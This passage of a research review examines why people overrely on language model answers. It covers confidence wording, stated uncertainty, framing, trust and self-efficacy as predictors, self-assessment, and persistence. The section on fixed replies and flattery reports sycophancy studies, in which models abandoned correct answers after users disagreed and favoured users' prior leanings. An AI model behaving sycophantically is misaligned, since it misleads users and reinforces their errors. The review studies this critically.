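With nothing else to go on, players followed the wording closely. In the experiment on earlier interactions, they relied on 95% of replies with confident phrases and 10% of those with doubtful ones. They relied on phrases in between, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", 52% of the time when the system otherwise sounded certain and 57% when it otherwise sounded doubtful, according to the results table (the text gives 49% and 54%). Players relied more on the doubtful system's moderately confident replies even though they thought it less competent and were less willing to work with it again. Even if a model matched each phrase to the answer's real chance of being right, people could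 still misread it, because they judge the phrase against the others they have seen.

Reliance also varied by a similar amount with the subject of the question. Players relied on moderately confident replies about 59% of the time in mathematics and algebra, compared with 50% to 53% in law, religion and philosophy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. But the questions differed in other ways too. For example, a question about polynomials may have seemed harder to look up than one about religion.

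The best-known result concerns politeness, and it is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract of the conference version, phrases such as "I'm happy to help!" make people see a model as more competent and, in turn, rely on it 30% more. In the 2024 experiment, greetings raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. The 30% was the gap in reliance between players who thought the polite system more competent and those who thought it less competent. The researchers randomised the greetings but could not randomise these opinions, so people who thought highly of the system may have relied on it more for other reasons.

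The game measures willingness to rely on an AI rather than overreliance, because it hides the answers and so players can't reject an absurd one.

### Multiplying confident errors by reliance

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, combined the game with a measure of how often models are wrong. They prompted three models to answer exam questions and say how sure they were, and calculated the share of strongly confident answers that were wrong. They then had bilingual speakers, 45 for each language paired with English, play the trivia game in both languages. The overreliance risk is the product of the two rates:

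overreliance risk = share of strongly confident answers that are wrong × share of strongly confident answers that people rely on

The table shows the most and least accurate of the three models.

| Language | People rely on | GPT-4o wrong | GPT-4o risk | Llama 3.1 8B wrong | Llama 3.1 8B risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% | 37.98% | 25.20% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% | 62.68% | 34.19% |
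| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% | 76.79% | 47.53% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% | 69.64% | 54.95% |

For GPT-4o in English, multiplying the reliance rate (0.6634) by the error rate (0.1126) gives a risk of 0.0747. Of every 100 strongly confident answers, about 11 would be wrong, and people would rely on seven or eight of those. In Japanese, they would rely on about 12 wrong answers per 100, partly because the model made more confident errors and partly because people relied more on confident phrases. GPT-4o's error rate was highest in French, but people relied on its confident phrases least there, so the risk was lower than in German or Japanese.

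People would rely on a wrong answer in 7.47% of cases where the model expressed strong confidence. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were strong, so this would happen in about three of every 100 replies (0.42 × 7.47). GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, but that may not protect Japanese speakers. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that it conveys less doubt.

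Multiplying the rates gives the true risk only if people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. This is almost unavoidable in the game, because people can't see the answers. In ordinary use they would reject some of the errors, so the product may overstate the risk. The error rates also come from exam questions in dozens of subjects, while the reliance rates come from geography trivia. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and Llama 3.1 from July 2024, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions of this kind. The reliance rates may have changed less than the error rates, but estimating today's risk would require measuring both again.

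### Stated uncertainty

If people rely less on answers that express doubt, models that admit doubt might reduce overreliance. The wording appears to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version of the same warning was less effective.

One experiment tested numerical uncertainty. It gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with fixed replies from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering. One group saw no information about uncertainty, another saw a single score for the whole reply, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the last saw the uncertain words highlighted. The highlighting increased agreement with the AI.

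Both the single score and the scores for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but neither raised their agreement with the AI. The scores for each step also reduced outside checking, and some people apparently used them instead of looking the answer up. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. This may be partly because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods of estimating uncertainty, which often give high confidence to wrong answers. A better-calibrated score might have helped more, but the questions were also very hard for people without medical training.

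### Machines, tools and companions

What people hear about language models before using one could also affect how they treat its answers. Chen and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. In a first experiment with 470 people, those who watched the companion video believed models had more mental abilities, such as having intentions, than other participants did.

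The second experiment, in August 2025, measured reliance. The 604 participants watched one of the videos or none and answered eight factual questions with Theta's help. Those who saw the companion video agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who saw no video. The machine and tool groups were also within two points of the group without a video. The differences were not statistically significant, even though the companion video changed what people believed about models.

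The machine video had a narrower effect. People who watched it followed 57% of contradictory replies, compared with 62% across all groups, but they followed consistent replies no less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine helps people stay alert. This is plausible, but the drop includes both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the video improved people's judgment. A single video before a short quiz is also a poor substitute for months of friendly conversation with a chatbot, and emotional attachment has little room to influence answers to factual questions.

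### Fixed replies and flattery

The researchers prepared Theta's replies and those in the medical experiment in advance, so everyone saw the same error in nearly the same words. This let them attribute a difference to one feature. In a live conversation, two people who ask the same question may receive different mistakes, and someone who asks for sources may also be more careful in other ways.

A fixed reply prevents the user from questioning the model. Theta's users could write a follow-up question but never received an answer. People may also behave differently when they control the conversation. Participants in the think-aloud study checked sources in 64% of the cases where they had them, compared with 26% in the online experiment, although the presence of a researcher may have encouraged them. A fixed reply also cannot change in response to the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects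 of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied its effects in live chats in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to another person. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one prompted to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat.

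The ordinary AI was already flattering, and it offered 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from their first leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used the more sycophantic version moved less from their first leanings, but their choices were not measurably more extreme than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chats outweighed the flattery.

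Earlier experiments were more worrying. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people became more certain and more extreme in their attitudes after talking to sycophantic models, and rated those models' replies as better. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. The findings do not necessarily conflict, because the earlier experiments measured attitudes rather than choices and often did not compare a typical model with no AI.

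Flattery is also easy to miss with the scores used to measure overreliance. It does the most harm when the AI supports someone's initial wrong answer, but RAIR and RSR leave those trials out. Conlon and Schwardmann's accuracy figure includes people who started out wrong, but an average gain could still hide a group whose mistakes the chatbot reinforced.

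## Self-efficacy, confidence and attitudes as predictors

One person may follow a wrong answer that another person rejects. To explain why, researchers have asked people what they believe about their own abilities and about AI. The results are hard to compare because researchers often use the same word for different beliefs. "Confidence", for example, can mean confidence in a skill, in a tool or in a single answer.

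At least five beliefs should be kept separate. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who use AI at work. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) had people plan events with optional AI advice. *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (Padiyath, Viramontes Vargas and colleagues, 2024) studied a university programming course. The sample questions in the table come from these three studies and from *The Decision to Verify*.

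| Belief | Sample question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy for the task | "How confident are you in your ability to do this task without GenAI?" | Lee and colleagues |
| Self-efficacy with AI tools | "How good do you think you are at working with Generative AI systems?" | Colombatto and colleagues |
| Confidence in a single answer | A rating from 1 to 10 of confidence in the answer just given | *The Decision to Verify* |
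| Trust in AI | "How confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?" | Lee and colleagues |
| General attitude toward AI | Agreement that leaning too heavily on ChatGPT might make it harder to learn to program | Padiyath and colleagues |

A student may be confident of getting working code from ChatGPT, doubt that they could write it alone, and still think AI is bad for education. Self-efficacy in programming and self-efficacy in using chatbots could have opposite effects, because students who doubt their programming have a reason to ask a chatbot for help, and those who doubt their skill with chatbots have a reason not to.

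People do not fully distinguish the five beliefs. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the AI's information and in working with the AI. The two ratings correlated at 0.77 before the task and 0.82 after it, so the researchers merged them. A study that links AI self-efficacy to reliance may therefore be detecting an effect of trust.

The questionnaires add to the confusion. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* defines AI self-efficacy as students' belief that they can use AI tools effectively to reach academic goals. But one item on the scale used in *Beyond Overlap* is about using AI to get one's way when someone objects, which has little to do with judging an AI's answer.

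### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Lee and colleagues recruited 319 people online who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks, including a nurse's leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetics and a lawyer's search for relevant laws. For each task, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence in doing it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

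The researchers measured critical thinking through self-reports. They first gave participants examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of a generated email or the accuracy of some code. Participants then answered yes or no to whether they had thought critically about each task, and explained why. They answered yes for 555 tasks (59%). They also rated whether the AI had increased or reduced the effort of six kinds of thinking, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas.

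The table shows how each belief or habit predicted a "yes" answer, after adjusting for the others and for age, gender, occupation and type of task. The last column gives the published coefficients as odds ratios.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds of a yes multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, per point | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in self, per point | +0.26 | 1.30 |
| Confidence in evaluating the output, per point | +0.31 | 1.36 |
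| Tendency to reflect on work, per standard deviation | +0.52 | 1.68 |
| Overall trust in AI, per standard deviation | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.99 |

Suppose a worker has a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task. One more point of confidence in the AI would lower that chance to about 43%, and one more point of self-confidence would raise it to about 66%. General trust in AI made no measurable difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ratings for each task already reflected its influence.

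The effort ratings show a similar pattern. People with more confidence in the AI said it had reduced the effort of five of the six kinds of thinking. People with more confidence in themselves reported more effort in applying knowledge and in evaluating, but only by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale for each extra point of confidence.

These results do not show that confidence in AI causes overreliance, because nobody checked whether the AI's output was right, and people may be most confident in AI on the tasks it does well. A worker who scrutinises a grammar correction less closely than a legal argument is behaving sensibly, and this behaviour would produce the same negative coefficient. Lee and colleagues also found that some participants confused less effort in general with less critical thinking, especially when they were satisfied with the output.

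Some participants did describe riskier habits in their written explanations. Eighty-three mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it as a reason for not thinking critically. Another 58 described trouble inspecting the output, for instance because they didn't know the subject, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. A few accepted the output by default because they doubted their own grammar or their ability to write a legal letter.

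### Trust in AI and wrong answers

Experiments with planted errors can test whether such beliefs predict what people do. After the puzzles, Shaw and Nave gave participants a trust scale, a need for cognition scale, and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). The table shows how the odds changed with each one-standard-deviation increase in a person's score. The figures for the second experiment are converted from its published coefficients.

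| Measure | Following wrong advice, first experiment | Following any advice, second experiment | Following wrong advice instead of giving the correct answer, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 2.51 | 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) | 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 1.09 (not significant) | 0.37 |

Of the three, only trust predicted reliance every time. In the first experiment, people followed about 80% of the wrong answers they consulted. With an odds ratio of 3.47 per standard deviation of trust, someone one standard deviation above average would follow roughly 93% of them, and someone one standard deviation below roughly 53%. People with more trust also opened the assistant more often.

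*The Decision to Verify* shows that trust can raise agreement with both right and wrong answers. In the experiment, 199 adults answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. Beside each question was a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI. The table gives odds ratios for agreeing with the chatbot, converted from the published coefficients and again for an increase of one standard deviation.

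| Predictor | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.72 | 2.03 |
| Familiarity with the topic | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Confidence in one's final answer | 1.06 (not significant) | 0.75 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Knowledge of chatbots (self-rated) | 0.86 (not significant) | 0.86 (not significant) |

Because the chatbot was right half the time, the gains and losses from trusting it roughly cancelled out, and trust did not predict participants' overall accuracy. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time, trusting participants would probably have done better than sceptical ones. Participants were poor at guessing which questions the chatbot would get wrong. When they thought a question was hard for it, they rejected its answer far more often, but they did so almost as readily when the answer was right as when it was wrong.

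Participants who trusted chatbots more were also much less likely to visit any ordinary websites to check the answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited such sites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no measurable effect on whether participants checked it, which suggests that checking was mostly a personal habit and rarely a response to a suspicious answer.

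Trust had a similar two-sided effect on experts in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which tested dermatologists with a decision-support system instead of a chatbot. Those with more trust accepted more correct advice (higher RAIR) but also gave up more of their own correct answers (lower RSR). The paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variance in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but its test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%. The larger figures match the size of the correlations (0.24 and 0.21), which seem to have been misreported as percentages of variance.

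The thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance* (Rejc, 2026) includes a study of 18 people who worked with faulty language-model guidance in an augmented-reality display. Those with more trust followed more of the errors, and eye tracking showed that they checked less, which may help explain why. But with so few people, a correlation must be about 0.47 or more to be statistically significant, and significant results from such small samples tend to overstate the true effect.

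### Need for cognition and expertise

The evidence on need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, is less consistent than the evidence on trust. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people followed the advice they had asked for. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition got more puzzles right when the assistant was wrong, but they also opened it less often, which may explain part of their advantage.

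The pooled result for need for cognition is clearer, but it compares people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle, so it reflects skill at puzzles as well as scepticism about AI. The result for fluid intelligence has the same problem. The assistant's wrong answers were the obvious ones, so people who are good at such puzzles would have avoided some of them anyway.

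Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, tested need for cognition together with self-efficacy and knowledge. Fifty students rated themselves on several scales, then worked through 14 Python programming problems, each with a suggestion from an AI assistant. Six suggestions contained planted errors, such as a missing parenthesis or a faulty loop condition.

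| Rated before the task | Correlation with appropriate reliance | Correlation with overreliance | Correlation with underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming self-efficacy | 0.33 | Not significant | −0.31 |
| Programming knowledge | 0.37 | Not significant | −0.44 |
| Need for cognition | 0.37 | Not significant | −0.31 |

Students with higher scores relied on the AI more appropriately, but mainly because they rejected fewer good suggestions. None of the scales significantly predicted who accepted the bad ones. This null result should be read cautiously, because Pitts and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with a higher need for cognition accepted fewer wrong recommendations. With 50 students, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not be significant, and the paper does not report the nonsignificant correlations. Each student's score for accepting bad suggestions is also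 imprecise because it is based on only six of them.

The positive results should also be read with caution. Pitts and colleagues correlated ten questionnaire scales with three measures of reliance. After a simple correction for 30 tests, only two correlations would remain significant: programming knowledge with less underreliance, and overreliance with trust in the chatbot, which students rated after the task.

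Knowledge of the subject seems to help: the experienced radiologists resisted more wrong suggestions than their junior colleagues. But people may misjudge their own knowledge. In *The Decision to Verify*, those who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. Participants rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's reply, so a fluent wrong answer may have made the topic feel familiar. People who rated their knowledge of chatbots highly were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong (odds ratio 1.51), although they were not measurably less likely to agree with it.

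### Rival predictions about self-efficacy

One common prediction is that people who doubt their own ability will defer to AI. Another is that self-assured people are at risk instead, because they dismiss good advice or feel too competent to need to check. Both predictions are plausible and have some support.

Colombatto and colleagues offer good evidence that self-doubt leads people to ask AI for advice. They had 200 people, chosen to match the US population by age and gender, plan four events, including a camping trip and an office retreat. Participants rated their confidence before each plan and could then press a button for advice from GPT-4. Those who pressed it tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI. Participants gave their ratings before seeing any advice on that plan, so that advice could not have caused the ratings.

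The researchers had also deleted an important step from each piece of advice. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. Low confidence can therefore lead to errors by making people more likely to consult a faulty source. The least confident people were not necessarily the worst at noticing what was missing.

Padiyath and colleagues found that programming students who reported using a language model on their first two assignments scored about half a point lower on a seven-point self-efficacy scale in the third week, after adjustment for major. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, a conceptual review, cites other studies in which people with low self-efficacy relied more on AI for decisions, emotional support and academic work. But it also cites a link between better academic performance and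 more reliance, which is hard to explain by self-doubt alone.

*AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, by contrast, found that students who reported more dependence on AI also reported higher academic self-efficacy, after adjustment for daily use, gender, age, year of study and college. One explanation it offers is that finishing work with AI makes students feel more capable. In that case, self-efficacy would be a result of using AI rather than a cause.

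Evidence on whether confidence leads people to reject good advice is also mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to underrely on AI. However, Pitts and colleagues found that students with higher self-efficacy rejected fewer good suggestions.

These findings are compatible if appropriate reliance depends on how well people's confidence matches their ability. Suppose two programmers are each 90% sure of their code, but one is right nine times in ten and the other five times in ten. Both will tend to keep their own version when the AI disagrees, which usually serves the first programmer well but leads the second to reject a lot of good advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju studied confidence that exceeded competence. In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, self-efficacy may mostly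 have reflected real skill, which would help students recognise good suggestions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally.

The idea that confident people check carelessly has the least direct support. The closest evidence is that feeling familiar with a topic has a harmful effect. But in the survey by Lee and colleagues, workers who were more confident in their own abilities reported more critical thinking, though they may also be more inclined to say that they think critically.

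Overall, the evidence suggests that low self-efficacy makes people more likely to ask for AI advice. Once people have seen a wrong answer, their trust in AI is a better predictor of whether they accept it than their self-efficacy is. Lee and colleagues found a similar imbalance in reported critical thinking, where a point of confidence in the AI made more than twice as much difference as a point of self-confidence. Colombatto and colleagues, however, cite earlier work on AI-assisted decisions in which self-confidence seemed to matter more than confidence in the AI.

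### Feeling overreliant

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they rely on AI too much. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, surveyed 776 people in February 2025, 88% of whom used language models for learning. Most of these learners did not feel overreliant. The survey could not test whether they were right, because it did not record which answers they had accepted or whether those answers were correct.

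Self-reports of overreliance are open to doubt because someone who accepts a false answer without noticing has no error to remember. The people who miss the most mistakes may therefore have the least reason to feel overreliant, while someone who catches an error may worry more despite having avoided the harm.

After the programming task, Pitts and colleagues asked students to rate how far they had accepted suggestions without understanding or checking them. These ratings correlated at 0.36 with the share of faulty suggestions the students had followed, so the two measures shared about 13% of their variance. The students had some awareness of their own overreliance, but far too little for a questionnaire to replace counting the faulty suggestions they followed.

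In the study by Padiyath and colleagues, students rated their own use of language models at 3.5 out of 5 on average and their classmates' use at 4.3, which suggests that people see overreliance more readily in others. The odds of having felt overreliant were 3.5 times as high among students who used a model to produce usable code, and 3.7 times as high among those who used it to avoid asking a person for help. Using a model for debugging or for explanations of concepts was not significantly linked to feeling overreliant.

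Feeling overreliant predicted self-efficacy better than the amount of use did. Students who had felt overreliant had lower self-efficacy at the end of the course (standardised coefficient −0.23). When the statistical model included reported use but not the feeling, the coefficient for use was 0.05 and not significant. Students can apparently use a language model often without losing confidence, although those who already lack confidence may be quicker to describe ordinary use as overreliance.

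General attitudes seem to affect whether and how much people use AI. Students who worried more that overreliance would harm their learning reported somewhat less use (standardised coefficient −0.18). In the survey by Terzimehić and colleagues, mistrust of the models' accuracy was one of the main barriers to learning with them. Surveys of regular users therefore miss many of the most sceptical people, and probably much of the underreliance too.

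### When questionnaires mislead

Many studies of attitudes measure every variable by questionnaire. *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, for example, used rating scales for trust in generative AI, dependence on it and self-efficacy in using it. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will score high on all three. Researchers call this shared-method bias, and it can create a correlation between unrelated beliefs.

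The statistical model in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students* explained 44% of the variance in self-efficacy. In the dermatologists' experiment, trust explained about 4% to 6% of the variance in observed reliance. The two figures are not directly comparable because the student model had several more predictors, but shared-method bias would also make the student figure higher.

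Dependence scales also measure something other than overreliance. One item in *Beyond Overlap* is about finding it "difficult to control the amount of time I spend using AI chatbots". A person could strongly agree with that item and still check every answer. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* avoids this problem by coding ChatGPT transcripts and counting how often a student accepted a wrong recommendation.

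Observing behaviour does not show whether the belief or the reliance came first. Shaw and Nave measured trust after their puzzles, and *The Decision to Verify* measured it after its questions, so a participant who caught the chatbot in an error may have reported less trust as a result. Rejc's participants did lose trust after early errors. Checking can also change confidence in a single answer, since a person who has looked up the correct answer has good reason to feel sure of it.

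In the experiment by Pitts and colleagues, students' general trust in AI before the task did not significantly predict overreliance, but their trust in the chatbot after the task correlated with it at 0.44. Students who missed the planted errors may have come away thinking that the chatbot was good. The questions also differed, because the first set was about AI for programming in general and the second was about this chatbot. Trust in a particular system may therefore be a better predictor than general trust, whether researchers measure it before or after the task.

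Researchers would have to manipulate self-efficacy to find out whether it changes reliance. They could give a randomly chosen half of participants an easy practice test and the other half a hard one, then count how many planted errors each group accepts. None of the studies above did this. Colombatto and colleagues measured beliefs beforehand, which helps show that the beliefs preceded the reliance but cannot rule out a common cause such as skill.

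The samples also limit the conclusions. Pitts and colleagues studied computing students who took part for extra credit, and Padiyath and colleagues studied one course at one American university, where students were allowed to use language models. Students are still learning the skills they are rating, so their self-doubt may often be justified. An experienced programmer with the same low score might be underestimating their ability to spot errors, and would gain more than a beginner from trusting their own judgment.

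## How use changes self-efficacy, self-assessment and persistence

Some researchers have measured people's beliefs about themselves repeatedly during a session to see whether using AI changes those beliefs. Others have taken the assistant away and tested how people manage alone.

### Self-efficacy during a writing session

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 native English speakers to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in up to 30 minutes, with GPT-4.1 in a panel beside the text. After each exchange with the model, participants rated from 1 to 7 their confidence that they could complete the task on their own and their trust in the model to support them.

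On average, self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per exchange and trust rose by 0.111. Participants averaged 4.7 exchanges, so each belief shifted by about half a point over a session, but most people's ratings changed little. Park and colleagues counted a change of two points or more as meaningful and sorted participants into five groups for each belief.

| Group | Path of the ratings | Self-efficacy | Trust |
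|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stayed close to the starting point | 171 (57%) | 231 (76%) |
| Decrease | Ended at least 2 points lower | 83 (27%) | 3 (1%) |
| Recovery | Fell at least 2 points, then came back | 33 (11%) | 16 (5%) |
| Increase | Ended at least 2 points higher | 12 (4%) | 47 (16%) |
| Reversion | Rose at least 2 points, then came back | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |

People whose self-efficacy fell used a larger share of their prompts to ask the model to edit their text ("Can you refine this and polish it up?") than people whose self-efficacy was stable. They also more often asked for an edit right after asking for a draft or another edit. People whose self-efficacy recovered asked for feedback on their drafts more often than those whose self-efficacy fell and stayed low.

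The groups also differed in authorship. Park and colleagues compared the wording and meaning of each final essay with the material the model had introduced. People whose self-efficacy fell wrote essays that contained more of the model's wording and ideas than the stable group's essays did. They also felt less like the author of the text and less in control of the writing. People whose self-efficacy recovered were between the other two groups in how much they felt like the author, but the amount of model material in their essays did not differ measurably from either group's.

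All of these links are correlational. Every participant had the model, so the study cannot show that the model lowered anyone's self-efficacy. People writing alone against the clock might also lose confidence as they discover how hard the essay is. It is also unclear whether losing confidence leads writers to ask for edits or seeing polished edits makes them lose confidence. Park and colleagues suggest that heavy editing both reflects low self-efficacy and may reinforce it. They write in their abstract that collaboration "generally decreased users' self-efficacy", which the study's design cannot establish.

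The rating scale may also exaggerate the contrast between falling self-efficacy and rising trust. The three largest self-efficacy groups started at about 6 out of 7, so most of these people could fall by two points but not rise by two. Those whose trust rose had started at 4 on average. The starting self-efficacy question was also about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about the specific essay. A confident writer may still doubt that they can write well on an unfamiliar topic.

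In Park and colleagues' regression, people who trusted the model more tended to lose less confidence in themselves. The predicted loss of self-efficacy per exchange was about 0.19 points for someone with a trust rating of 4, 0.115 for someone with the average rating of 6, and about 0.08 for someone with a rating of 7. This result does not fit the idea that trust in a model simply replaces confidence in oneself.

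### Estimated and actual scores

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, studied whether people know how well they have done with AI. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Participants answered 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and then estimated how many they had got right. Those with AI had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per question.

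| Group | People | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 16.5 | 13.0 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Study 1 had no comparison group of its own, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its participants with 3,543 people from an earlier study, who averaged 9.45 without AI. They estimated that the upward bias in self-assessment was about twice as large with AI. This suggests that AI raises people's opinion of their performance more than the performance itself.

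Study 2 doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers recruited people with and without AI at the same time and promised both groups a bonus for accurate estimates. With AI, scores were 3.6 points higher and estimates were 3.5 points higher, so people overestimated themselves by about the same amount with or without it. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. But it measures the effect of AI better than a comparison with participants from an older study does.

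AI did not seem to make people worse at spotting their own errors. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and Fernandes and colleagues calculated how often a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 62% with AI and 61% without. A figure of 50% would mean that confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

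Study 1 also included a question close to self-efficacy. Before and after the task, participants estimated how many of the 20 questions they could solve without AI, and the averages were 11.64 and 11.61. People's average opinion of their unaided ability therefore barely changed after about 40 minutes with ChatGPT, whereas self-efficacy fell during Park and colleagues' writing sessions. The tasks may explain the difference, because a writer can see the model produce a more polished version of their own paragraph, while someone who pastes in a logic question may never compare the answer with their own.

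### Low and high performers

In the Dunning–Kruger effect, people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves most, while people who do well are more accurate or even underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared with AI, yet in Study 1 the lowest-scoring group still overestimated itself more than the highest-scoring group did. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and estimated 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5 points. The 22 people in the highest-scoring group scored 16 and estimated 17.7, which is 1.7 points too high.

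The claim depends on a stricter test. As with the least accurate doctors in Madrid, some of the lowest scorers may just have been unlucky, which would make their estimates look too high. Fernandes and colleagues therefore fitted a model that separates skill from two kinds of misjudgment:

actual share correct = Φ(skill)

estimated share correct = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A positive bias raises everyone's estimate. If noise equals 1, estimates rise as much as skill does, and weak and strong performers misjudge their skill by the same amount. If noise is greater than 1, estimates vary less than skill does, so weak performers overestimate themselves more than strong ones. In Study 1, the estimated noise was 1.78 without AI and 1.01 with it. In Study 2, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it, but the two uncertainty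 ranges overlapped.

By this test, weak performers using AI were not clearly worse at judging their own performance than strong ones. This doesn't show that AI improved their self-assessment, because ChatGPT moved most scores closer to 14 and so reduced the differences in performance. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people similarly skilled without making them more self-aware.

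People who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly also overestimated their scores more, though the correlation was only about 0.2 in each study. Neuroscience News's *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* presents this as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves most.

People can also underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted lower scores on a final test than they achieved. Those without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and those with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant.

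### Giving up when the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments, of about 13 to 15 minutes each, on 1,222 people recruited online. Live Science covered the research in October 2026 in *10 minutes is all it takes*, reporting that brief AI help can erode people's motivation.

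In each experiment, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive the solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group got three more problems to do alone. The control group did all the same problems without AI. Everyone received a flat payment, wrong answers carried no penalty, and participants could skip any problem. The table shows the results for the last three problems.

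| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (difference not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in Experiment 1 may partly reflect uneven exclusions. Liu and colleagues kept only people who solved at least three of the first 12 problems, which was easy with an assistant that could supply the answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group. Experiment 2 fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions, which disappeared at the same point as the assistant.

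With these improvements, the difference in skipping shrank to three percentage points, about one extra skipped problem for every 11 people, and could be due to chance. The drop in correct answers also shrank but remained significant. The reading experiment, which also tested people beforehand, found significant differences in both skipping and correct answers. The evidence that people did worse on their own after using AI is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more often.

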